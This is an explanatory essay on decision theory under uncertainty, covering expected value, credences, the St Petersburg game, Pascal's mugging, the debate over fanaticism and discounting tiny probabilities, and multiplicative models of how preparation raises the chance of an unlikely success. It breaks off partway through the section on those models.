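# Rational action toward unlikely goals, and the weight of improbable outcomes in decisions

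## Probability, odds and expected value: the background

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. It includes choices where the most likely result is a poor guide to what to do. A person can have good reason to pursue a goal they will probably miss, or to guard against a loss they will probably never suffer.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. For example, a project might cost 10 units and have a 2% chance of producing a result worth 1,000 units, and otherwise produce nothing. Success leaves the backer 990 units ahead and failure leaves them 10 behind, so the expected value of backing the project is 0.02 × 990 + 0.98 × (−10) = +10, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

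The project is worth trying even though it has a 98% chance of failing, because whether an attempt is worthwhile depends on how all its possible outcomes compare with those of the alternative. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a sound decision rule takes into account all the outcomes an act might bring about, not only the best, the worst or the most likely. The chance of success still matters a great deal. At 1% the project would only break even, and at half a percent the backer should expect to lose 5 units.

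This reasoning dates back at least to the Port-Royal *Logic*, which Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole published in 1662. Ian Hacking, in *The Emergence of Probability*, traces the first use of the word "probability" for something measurable to the book's closing pages. There, Arnauld and Nicole criticise people who consider only the size of what they hope for or fear. In their example, ten players stake a crown each and one of them takes the pot. Each player stands to win nine crowns or lose one, but losing is nine times as likely, so the expected gain is zero: 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Arnauld and Nicole note that lotteries are worse, because the organiser usually keeps a tenth of the fund. With that cut, the winner among the ten players would gain only eight crowns, and each player should expect to lose a tenth of a crown. A ticket in such a lottery and the 2% project will both probably come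 to nothing, but only the project has a positive expected value.

### Value, utility and the umbrella

Value, meaning money or any other countable good, differs from utility, which measures how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. The classic reason for distinguishing them, which Bernoulli gave in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), is that a poor man generally gets more utility than a rich man from an equal gain.

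The project's "units" are units of utility wherever the two differ, and their size matters as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a long walk with a 60% chance of rain. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella is worth 5, being wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain and leaving it yields 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it yields 4. The walker should then leave it at home, even though it will still probably rain.

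### Credence and conditional probability

The 2% needs explaining, since nobody can run a one-off project a thousand times and count the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates three concepts of probability. The first is how strongly evidence supports a claim, as when geological data make a major Californian earthquake likely this decade. The second is a physical tendency, such as that of a radium atom to decay. The third is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, usually called credence and expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Most of the numbers people attach to unlikely undertakings are credences, and some are based on much better evidence than others.

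One way to measure a credence is to ask what price the person considers fair for a bet. Someone with a credence of 0.02 in a project's success would consider 2 units a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a bet that pays 100 if the project succeeds. This method has limits, including when the bet is on a catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts that during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. He could not have spent the winnings if the world had ended, so betting prices are weak evidence of what people believe about the end of the world.

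Credences also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a planner gives 1% to success by one route, 1% to success by another, and, knowing that at most one of them can work, still gives only 1% to success by either. A bettor can sell her a bet on each route for 0.01 and buy from her a bet on "either" for 0.01, where each bet pays 1 if it wins. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so she loses 0.01. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and Frank Ramsey used the idea in the 1920s to argue that rational credences obey the rules of probability. For anyone with an unlikely goal, this means that the chances of success by separate routes add up, even when each looks negligible by itself.

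Consistency is a weak standard, because a person can hold absurd credences that fit together. Credences can also be tested for calibration, which requires that about 2% of the claims to which a person gives 2% turn out true. A single failed project is almost no evidence against a 2% estimate of its success, because the estimate already made failure likely. Even a hundred independent failures in a row would be only moderate evidence against such estimates, because projects with a true 2% chance produce such a run about 13% of the time.

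Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. The formula is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero. The probability that a fair die shows a 1, given that it shows an odd number, is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. Suppose the project has a 2% chance of success and can succeed only if a prototype works, which has a 20% chance of happening. The probability of success given a working prototype is 0.02 / 0.20 = 10%. A backer who sees the prototype work should raise their estimate of success from 2% to 10%, and one who sees it fail should lower it to zero.

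### Odds and bits

Odds express a probability p as the ratio of the chance that an event happens to the chance that it doesn't, p / (1 − p). Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and each additional bit doubles the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds (bits) | Probability after one more bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.63 | 2.0% |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −5.61 | 3.9% |
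| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.17 | 18.2% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +3.17 | 94.7% |

Measuring odds in bits is convenient because evidence can then be added. The prototype is certain to work if the project is going to succeed, and has about an 18.4% chance of working if the project is going to fail. A working prototype is therefore about 5.4 times as likely if the project is going to succeed, so seeing one multiplies the odds of success by 5.4, which adds 2.44 bits. Starting from −5.61 bits, that gives −3.17 bits, or a 10% probability, the same answer as before.

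As the last column of the table shows, one bit, which doubles the odds, raises the probability of success by about one percentage point from 1%, nearly seventeen from 50%, and fewer than five from 90%. These differences reflect the slope of the logistic success curve, on which models of preparation rely. A report that the odds of success have doubled can therefore describe a large improvement or a tiny one, and the listener cannot tell which without knowing the starting probability.

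### Why an average should guide a single choice

The project's expected value is +10, but the backer will either gain 990 units or lose 10. Why should an average that never occurs guide the decision?

One answer is based on long-run averages. By the laws of large numbers, the average result of many independent repetitions of the same gamble is very likely to be close to its expected value. When success is unlikely, though, this can take a very large number of repetitions. A backer of a hundred independent projects like this one spends 1,000 units and can expect two successes on average. They have a 60% chance of finishing ahead, a 27% chance of exactly one success, which just covers the outlay, and a 13% chance of losing the whole outlay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility lists further objections. People choose a career or a spouse a handful of times at most.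 Real trials are often not independent. For example, a patient who stays ill after one course of antibiotics is more likely to stay ill after the next. And the laws establish only a high probability of ending near the average.

A different defence, which applies to single choices as well as repeated ones, comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. The strength of this defence depends on whether rationality requires obeying the axioms, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing account of how to choose means to ends, and names four main challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods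 that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

These challenges are mostly manageable for a modest gamble like the 2% project. A backer who owns many times 10 units can treat the average as a fair guide. A backer staking their last 10 units has a reason to decline, which they can express by assigning a much lower utility to losing them. The challenges become more serious as the probability shrinks and the prize grows, and some philosophers respond by ignoring probabilities below a threshold.

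### The level of a probability and the change an action makes

The example so far assumes that the project is the only way to get the result. Suppose instead that the result has a 1.5% chance of happening without the project, perhaps because somebody else is working on it, and that the project raises this to 2%. The chance of success is still 2%, but the project now adds only half a percentage point. That is worth 5 units and the project costs 10, so it is no longer worth doing.

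The expected gain from an action is therefore the change it makes to the probability of an outcome, multiplied by the value of that outcome, minus the cost of the action. Raising the chance of a 1,000-unit result from 2% to 3% is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units before costs, and so is raising it from 90% to 91%. If an action would leave the chance at 90%, the high probability is no reason to take it.

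People confuse how likely an outcome is with how much their own action changes that likelihood. A volunteer may join a campaign because it looks sure to win, even though one more volunteer would make no difference. Another may refuse to join a campaign because it will probably lose, even though refusing lowers its chance of winning from 3% to 2%. Arnauld and Nicole came close to this distinction in the *Logic*. Their advice concerns events that "we may either promote or prevent" by care and foresight, and they object to a terror of thunder partly because the fear does nothing to avert the lightning.

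Decision theorists disagree over exactly how to define the probability of an outcome "given" an act. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability, which reflects what the act would indicate as well as what it would cause. Causal decision theory, on its standard versions, counts only what the act would cause. The two theories give different advice in Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The player can take the closed box alone or together with an open box that holds $1,000. Taking the closed box alone is good evidence that it contains the million, so evidential decision theory recommends doing that. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. The two theories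 agree in more ordinary choices, where a person's decision carries no information about circumstances beyond their control. The 2% project is such a choice, and "the change an action makes" means the change it causes in what follows.

### Gains, disasters and escapes

People use "improbable" for three different things, which are an unlikely gain, an unlikely disaster, and an unlikely escape from a likely disaster. The 2% project is an unlikely gain. An example of an unlikely disaster is a 2% chance of losing 1,000 units, which a precaution costing 10 units would remove entirely. An example of an unlikely escape is a loss of 1,000 units that is certain unless someone acts, with a remedy costing 10 units that works 2% of the time. Each of the three actions shifts a probability by two percentage points, with 1,000 units at stake, and each has an expected value of 0.02 × 1,000 − 10 = +10 units.

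The arithmetic is the same for unlikely gains and unlikely disasters, but the likely mistakes differ. With unlikely gains, the common mistake is to focus on the prize and forget the odds, as lottery players do. With unlikely disasters, people can take too much care or too little. Arnauld and Nicole tell of a princess who heard that a falling roof had crushed some people and then would not enter any house until someone had inspected its roof. Other people skip a small precaution because the disaster probably won't happen. They are slow to learn from experience that this is a mistake, because 98 times in 100 the person who skips the precaution comes to no harm and the person who takes it seems to have wasted 10 units.

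An unlikely escape is harder to think about because the improbable outcome is the only good one, and its low probability can make any effort feel pointless even when the effort is what keeps that probability above zero. If the disaster would destroy the 10 units anyway, keeping them is worth less than it seems, which favours using them for the remedy. The same reasoning can make reckless gambles seem to risk little, but a gamble that cuts the chance of escape from 2% to 1% does as much harm, in expected value, as one that cuts it from 90% to 89%.

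The arithmetic takes the probabilities as given, but in practice people usually dispute them. It also leaves three questions open. When does an unlikely goal or outcome deserve the full weight that expected value assigns to it? Can preparation raise the chance of an unlikely success enough to justify the effort? And how should people choose when the available forecasts of catastrophe are very pessimistic and possibly wrong?

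## Formal results on whether very small probabilities should count

Expected value reasoning counts every nonzero probability, however small. A one-in-a-billion chance of a prize gets a billionth of the weight of a certainty, but a large enough prize can offset the low probability. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued for three centuries over whether a sensible person should follow this rule even when the probabilities are tiny. Recent work has turned much of the argument into proofs about which principles are consistent with one another.

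### The St Petersburg game

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli devised the game that started the argument over very small probabilities. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and 2ⁿ dollars if it takes n. The chance that the game lasts exactly n flips is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = $1 to the expected value. Since the game has no maximum length, the total is infinite. A player who went by expected winnings would give everything they owned to play once, although half of all games pay $2 and only one in 1,024 pays more than $1,024.

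Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, discussed the game in the 1738 essay that distinguished money from utility. On his account the largest prizes add little utility, so the game is worth only a modest sum. But the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the problem returns if the organiser raises the prizes until their utilities, rather than their dollar amounts, are 2, 4, 8 and so on. The revised game has infinite expected utility for anyone whose utility has no upper limit.

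Nicolaus instead proposed ignoring very small probabilities. In a 1714 letter quoted in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), he wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold. He reasoned that a man of 56 has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying within the day and does not worry about it, so people may treat any smaller chance as zero. With that threshold the St Petersburg game is worth $13, because the chance that it lasts exactly 14 flips is only 1 in 16,384.

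The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the proposal in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. His threshold is far lower, at about one in two quadrillion, which makes the game worth $50. Monton favors discounting because a person has only one life, and someone who keeps paying for extreme long shots will almost certainly end it poor.

### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging has done more than any other case to make discounting small probabilities attractive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published it in 2009 after informal discussions among several people, including the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the version in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), a stranger asks for a small amount of money and promises in return to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. If the victim's credence that the stranger is telling the truth is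 one in a quadrillion, the expected benefit of paying is a thousand happy days. If the victim's credence is lower, the stranger can promise more happy days.

The victim can refuse if their credence falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, so that they consider a reward a thousand times larger at most a thousandth as likely. This may be a reasonable way to respond to strangers, but the rules of probability do not require it. The mugger needs only one promise whose reward is large enough to outweigh its lower probability.

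Kosonen also uses another case to attack the argument that maximising expected value works out better over many repetitions. Satan offers to flip a heavily biased coin. Heads will bring happiness on an immense number of planets, and tails will bring fifty years of excruciating pain to everyone on Earth. After each tails he makes the same offer again, up to 20 million times. The chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex, a number with a googol (10¹⁰⁰) zeros, but the reward is so large that accepting maximises expected value every time. Someone who always accepts is nevertheless almost certain to do far worse than someone who always refuses. Nicolausian discounting gives the intuitive answer in both this case and the mugger's, because a discounter ignores the possibility that the mugger has magic and the possibility that Satan's coin lands heads.

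### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of avoiding such conclusions has drawbacks. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers a hundred years, with the probability again multiplied by 0.999, and keeps offering trades on the same pattern.

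| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by a tenth of one percent, so each looks like an improvement. "Better than" also seems to be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Together these judgements imply that the last ticket is better than the first, although its holder will almost certainly die that night.

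The same reasoning works for any good that can come in ever larger amounts, and for any starting amount and any final probability above zero. Every theory must therefore be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory ranks some tiny chance of a vast good above any sure good, a view most philosophers now call fanaticism. A timid theory permits someone to refuse a slight drop in probability no matter how much the reward grows. A non-transitive theory allows each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

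Few decision theorists choose the non-transitive option. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with what they started with, minus the fees.

Timidity is hard to accept when applied to ordinary numbers, though it can look like common sense. Suppose a timid person thinks that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make the machine save 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it will fail and save only 999. This is plainly an improvement. A further change that raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a failure to 998 is also an improvement. After a thousand such changes, the machine saves nobody when it fails, which leaves a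 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people. The timid person must either reject one of these changes or give up transitivity.

Fanaticism has its own problems. Even without accepting the rest of expected utility theory, fanatics can construct a version of the St Petersburg game that they prefer to every one of its possible prizes. Suppose a fanatic can choose between two such games, one played with a blue coin and one with a green coin. The blue game is better because it pays slightly more for every number of flips. But whatever prize she wins in the blue game, she would give it up to play the green game. If she can swap after learning her prize, she is certain to end up with the game she knew was worse.

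A fanatic who prefers a tiny chance of an enormous finite reward to a sure good must also prefer the same chance of an infinite reward. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, only proof that the infinite reward was impossible could then persuade her to take the sure good.

### The case for fanaticism

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) makes the most thorough case for fanaticism. In its central example, a donor can either spend $2,000 on bednets and save one life from malaria for certain, or fund speculative physics research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson's intuition favours the bednets, but he gives it little weight because people handle small probabilities badly even in familiar settings. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse conclusions than accepting it.

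One of Wilkinson's arguments has the same structure as the devil's trades, with lives saved instead of years lived. It depends on the premise that a large enough increase in the reward can always make up for some very small proportional drop in its probability. An opponent can reject this premise, and Wilkinson concedes that giving it up may seem a minor loss.

He puts more weight on a principle called Scale Independence, which requires that multiplying all the values in a choice by the same positive number should not change which option is better. Suppose someone would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number. If they would give up one sure life for such a chance, they violate Scale Independence, because multiplying everything by 1,000 reverses their preference. If they would not, they must refuse the long shot however small the sure benefit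 is. There must then be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no reward at the lower probability is better than the most trivial benefit at the higher one.

The best reply is to deny Scale Independence. A person might reasonably give up saving one life for a 90% chance of saving two, yet refuse to stake all of humanity on a 90% chance of doubling its size. The proportions are the same, but only the second gamble could leave nobody alive. Wilkinson objects that each additional life has the same value as the one before. That may be true, but how much risk someone should take for an outcome is a separate question from how good it is, and it is reasonable to care about securing enough.

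Wilkinson's strongest argument uses uncertainty about things that nobody can change. Suppose someone would rather save one life for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number. The total value of the world also depends on how well life went in the distant past, for instance in ancient Egypt, which nobody knows. Suppose the person's uncertainty about this is very wide, with extremes much more likely than on an ordinary bell curve. Saving one life for certain then hardly changes the chance that the world's total value reaches any given level. The long shot raises that chance by one in a million times the chance that the total would otherwise fall short, which is about one half for a middling level, so the increase there is about one in two million. If the uncertainty is spread over a million lives or more, and the prize is large enough, the long shot gives at least as good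 a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Stochastic Dominance, a principle nearly all decision theorists accept, then requires the person to take the long shot.

Their decision about a life today therefore depends on how unsure they are about the Bronze Age. If historians settled the matter, the person would go back to preferring the sure life whatever the answer was, assuming that a known amount of past value should never affect the choice. So they must take the long shot while knowing that any answer would make them regret it.

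Fanatics face the same trouble, which weakens this argument. It relies on Negative Reflection, the principle that someone should not rank one option above another if, no matter what they learned, it would not be better. The fanatic with the two coins violates this principle because she ranks the blue game above the green one even though she knows that every possible result of the blue coin would make her prefer the green. Kosonen sets out a proof that Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that fanaticism is false. If we add a principle about known background value, they also imply that it is true. We therefore have to give up at least one of these attractive principles, and the argument cannot show that it should be the one fanatics would like to give up.

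### Where to draw the line

Nicolausian discounting fits most people's reactions to the mugger, but it is surprisingly hard to state. In its simplest form, a person ignores every outcome whose probability is below a threshold. In a raffle where each of 20,000 tickets wins a different valuable prize, every prize has a probability of 1 in 20,000. Someone using Buffon's threshold would ignore them all and treat a ticket as worthless, even though it is certain to win. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a 50% chance of ten more happy years. A person following the simple rule would count this chance if it were described as a single outcome, but ignore it if it were described as thousands of different ways the ten years might go, each of them improbable.

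The same difficulty arises when a risk is repeated over time. Someone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day is ignoring a chance of about 3.6% over a year.

A discounter therefore needs a rule for telling which small probabilities to ignore. Some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore. The philosopher Pietro Cibinel argues that a rule for separating these from the problem cases will either lead to fanatical choices as bad as the ones it was meant to prevent or produce circular preferences.

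The most promising repair is tail discounting. A person ranks the outcomes from worst to best, rather than considering each one separately, and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. This handles the raffle correctly because most of the prizes lie between the two ends, and the result does not depend on how finely anyone divides the outcomes.

Tail discounting still has a problem near its threshold. Beckstead and Thomas note that if the threshold is 0.00001, a tail discounter ignores a prize whose probability is just below it. But for any sure good, the discounter would prefer a 0.000011 chance of some large enough prize. A tail discounter could also prefer a chance of creating a single life to a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives because the first probability is a trillionth of a percent above the threshold and the second is a trillionth of a percent below it.

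Discounters can also accept avoidable losses. Kosonen singles out the Independence Money Pump, named after the axiom that discounters violate: if X is better than Y, then a given chance of X should be better than the same chance of Y. Suppose a discounter uses Buffon's threshold and must choose between saving ten lives for certain and a 1 in 5,000 chance of saving a million. She prefers the gamble, which saves 200 lives in expectation. Now suppose she will face this choice only if she first wins a draw with a 10% chance. Before the draw, the gamble offers a 1 in 50,000 chance of saving a million people, which she ignores, so she would rather plan to save the ten. But she knows that if she wins the draw, she will choose the gamble. She would therefore accept a binding deal that saves only nine people if she wins, even though she could save ten by sticking to her plan.

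One reply is that she should stick to it. That would avoid the loss, but if she won the draw, she would have to follow a calculation that no longer describes her situation and turn down an option she then considers much better.

### Positions in between

Many decision theorists avoid fanaticism by putting an upper limit on utility rather than a lower limit on probability. Outcomes can keep getting better, but each improvement adds less, and utility never passes the limit. If a sure good has 1% of the maximum utility, then no prize with a probability below 1% can outweigh it. This blocks Pascal's mugging and gives the St Petersburg game a finite value without violating any axiom of expected utility theory.

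An upper limit on value has a drawback when life is already very good. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a fair coin. One pays 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other pays 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years brings someone close enough to the limit, they should choose the first bet to avoid the extra second of misery. An upper limit can also encourage long shots. In a world that is almost certainly near the limit already, it may be better to help a few people in the unlikely event that history was terrible without our knowing it than to help everybody in the likely event that it was not.

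In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuition against fanaticism. The intuition covers small changes in probability as well as small probabilities. Someone who would save one life rather than take a one-in-a-million chance of a vast good should presumably also save the life rather than raise the chance of that good from 50% to 50.0001%. But these preferences can be circular. Suppose a machine will release one of a million numbered balls at random. A person accepts a change that saves one more life whichever ball comes out, but a million fewer if it is ball 1. She then accepts the same change for ball 2, and then for each remaining ball. Each time, she accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a great loss in exchange for saving one life for certain. After a million changes, the outcome for every ball has gained a million lives and lost a million,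 so she is back where she started, even though she judged every change an improvement.

Tarsney therefore favours a permissive view, on which rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. A person may put a limit on utility, or have no settled preference between a sure good and some long shots, provided that they never follow a plan that leaves them with something plainly worse than they could have had. This view avoids the worst results on both sides, but it offers little help in deciding which long shots to back, because two people with the same evidence and values could rationally make opposite choices.

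The philosopher Jacob Barrett defends a firmer rejection of fanaticism, which he calls moderation. He argues that some of the arguments for fanaticism succeed only against crude forms of moderation, and that the others raise problems for fanatics too. The example of the two coins supports his second point. A problem for both views is no reason to become a fanatic, but moderates must still decide which of their principles to give up.

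Being unsure of a probability is different from knowing that it is zero, which weakens another defence of rounding down, that tiny estimates are unreliable. Hardly anyone can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, but this kind of uncertainty can favour the long shot. Suppose the best guess is one in a million, and the true figure is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The average of those two figures is about five in a million, so the uncertainty makes the long shot look better. Unreliability is a good reason to lower an estimate, though not to zero, when someone has picked the most impressive long shot from a large number, since it probably stood out partly because of an overestimate.

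Other philosophers think that probability is the wrong test for which outcomes to ignore. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, compares two requests for his pocket change. In Mugger, a shifty man promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord promises that if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days, he will release medicine that would save millions of children. Kaczmarek would refuse the first and accept the second, even if their expected values were the same. His reason is that snow in Los Angeles is merely rare, while the spell could work only if our understanding of the world were badly wrong. He proposes that people may ignore outlandish outcomes, meaning those that are possible only under models of the world that they hardly believe.

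This explains the pair of cases better than any threshold on the probability of the outcome. However, it still depends on a threshold for how little someone must believe a model before they can ignore it. Kaczmarek rejects a version without one. He clearly shouldn't switch on a machine in his garage if one theory of physics implies that it will destroy the world, a rival theory implies that it will do nothing, and he finds the two equally likely. This holds however strange the first theory looks to a believer in the second. Martin Smith independently proposes a similar test of far-fetchedness in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*. As Kaczmarek reads him, Smith would let people ignore the snow as well.

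Another response is to stop looking for a general rule. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, treats decision theory as a tool that people did without for most of history and may set aside when it leads to bad results. This is probably close to what most people do. But people still need a way to decide when the stakes are too large for the tool, and the disputed cases are those where they disagree about that.

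### Unlikely disasters

The same three-way choice applies to losses. A fanatic would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a minute chance of suffering for vastly longer. A timid person would turn down a large reduction in possible suffering if it slightly raised the chance of suffering at all. Many people find fanaticism about disasters easier to accept than fanaticism about prizes, perhaps because it resembles buying insurance.

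Thresholds also look less attractive when many generations face the same risk. Asteroids more than ten kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every 150 million years, so the chance of a hit in the next century is about 1 in 1.5 million. Someone using Buffon's threshold would spend nothing on preparing for one. If every generation reasoned that way, nobody would ever prepare, even though the chance of a hit over 15,000 years reaches the threshold.

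The best-known formal result about unlikely disasters is the dismal theorem, which the economist Martin Weitzman published in 2009 and applied to climate change. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so their estimates have a fat tail, meaning that the probability of warming falls slowly as the warming gets more extreme. Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In his model, the harm grows faster than its probability shrinks, as in a St Petersburg game with losses instead of prizes. The expected benefit of securing a little more consumption for the future is then infinite, so people today should be willing to give up almost anything for it.

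Critics such as the economist William Nordhaus replied that the infinity depends on both assumptions. If even the worst catastrophe causes a finite loss, the expected loss is finite too. That removes the absurd conclusion, but the amount worth spending may then depend heavily on how bad the modeller assumes the worst case is, which cannot be determined from climate data.

### Small chances of making a difference

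A very small probability can also be the chance that one person's action changes an outcome. Suppose two candidates each have about a 50% chance of winning an election, and one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. If the better candidate would bring benefits worth $100 to each of ten million people, the vote's expected benefit to the population is 0.000001 × $1 billion = $1,000. The vote is very unlikely to change the result, even though neither result is improbable and the voter doesn't have to believe anything strange.

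Whether a discounter ignores the vote depends on the kind of discounting they use. Someone who ignores improbable situations, such as a tie that one vote would break, will see no point in voting to change the result. A tail discounter will count the vote in full, because both possible results are far too likely to fall into the slices they ignore. Counting it seems more reasonable, because a candidate will lose if a million supporters each stay at home on the grounds that one vote almost certainly won't matter. Kosonen discusses such cases, in which each person discounts their own small effect and the group does badly as a result.

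Seat belts are different, because the event itself is unlikely on any one trip. Suppose wearing a belt has a 1 in 10 million chance of saving the driver's life each time. A driver who considers each trip separately could ignore that chance under Buffon's threshold or a much lower one. Over 50,000 trips, however, the belt has about a 0.5% chance of saving the driver's life, which is well above Buffon's threshold. It is more sensible to evaluate the habit of wearing a belt than each trip separately.

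A person can vote or wear a seat belt without accepting fanaticism. The chances of making a difference are small, but people understand how elections and crashes work, the benefits are limited, and the small effects add up over many voters or trips. The mugger's promise lacks all three features. A donation towards preventing a global catastrophe may fall between the two. It may slightly reduce a risk that is not small in itself, as a vote changes a candidate's chances, but its expected value may also depend on speculative estimates of how many people could live in the future.

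### How small is too small

The proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities vary enormously, but all of them are low. Buffon's is 1 in 10,000 and Monton's is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. A 1% chance is 100 times Buffon's threshold and about 20 trillion times Monton's, so neither threshold justifies dismissing a project with a 1% chance of success or a disaster with a 5% chance of happening.

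An upper limit on utility can matter at these higher probabilities, but only when the sure alternative is a sizeable fraction of the best possible outcome. Ordinary risk aversion can also matter, as it does for a backer staking their last 10 units. Neither makes a 1% chance equivalent to zero, but both are reasons to examine what someone would give up.

The disputes can return when many people share the work. Suppose a thousand people contribute equally to a project and together raise its chance of success from zero to 1%. Each contributor adds about 1 in 100,000, which is below Buffon's threshold and far above Monton's. If all of them applied Buffon's threshold to their own contributions, they would abandon the project, even though its total chance of success is a hundred times that threshold.

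## Models of how preparation raises the chance of an unlikely success

The value of each contribution to a shared project depends on how the project would succeed. Effort affects a project that needs four things to go right differently from one that needs only one success in many attempts. Some preparation also works indirectly, through enabling conditions such as trained staff, money in reserve or a law that permits a trial. These make success possible or more likely but do not produce it alone. Four simple models help show when such preparation is worthwhile, though each rests on an assumption that often fails in practice.

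### When several conditions must all hold

Suppose a new medical device will succeed only if its makers find funding, the design works, a regulator approves it and hospitals adopt it. If these conditions are independent and have chances q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄, the chance of success is q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄. With each at 30%, that is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Doubling the chance of any one condition doubles the chance of success.

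| Conditions raised from 30% to 60% | Chance of success | Points added by the latest improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8% | – |
| One | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| Two | 3.2% | 1.6 |
| Three | 6.5% | 3.2 |
| Four | 13.0% | 6.5 |

The fourth improvement adds eight times as many percentage points as the first, although it may take no more work. Someone deciding whether to make the first should therefore ask whether anybody will make the other three. A backer with two such projects also does better to concentrate on one, because making all four improvements to it produces 0.14 successes on average across the two projects, while making two improvements to each produces 0.06.

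The economist Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) used the same multiplication to explain differences in wages and output. The title refers to the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, making a product takes n tasks, a mistake in any task can ruin the product, and a firm cannot replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. A skilled worker adds most where the other workers are also skilled, so the firms with the best staff bid the most for another skilled worker. Small differences in skill also compound across tasks. With ten tasks, workers who each succeed 95% of the time make a sound product about 60% of the time, while workers who each succeed 90% of the time do so about 35% of the time.

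When a plan needs several independent conditions to hold, adding a percentage point to the probability of the least likely one helps most, because the gain is proportional to the product of the other probabilities. If a plan needs two conditions with probabilities of 10% and 90%, its chance of success is 9%. Raising the 10% to 20% increases that chance to 18%, while raising the 90% to 100% increases it only to 10%. The less likely condition may, however, be unlikely because it is hard to make more likely.

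Doing the work in stages can lower its expected cost. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands only if his assistants' work on the rest of the figure was acceptable. Suppose each of the four conditions costs 10 units to attempt. Attempting all of them at once costs 40 units, so the project breaks even only if success is worth about 4,900. Attempting them in turn and stopping at the first failure has an expected cost of 10 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027), or about 14 units, so the project breaks even if success is worth about 1,750.

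All this arithmetic assumes that the conditions are independent, and they rarely are. The rule that always holds uses conditional probabilities:

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A, B and C)

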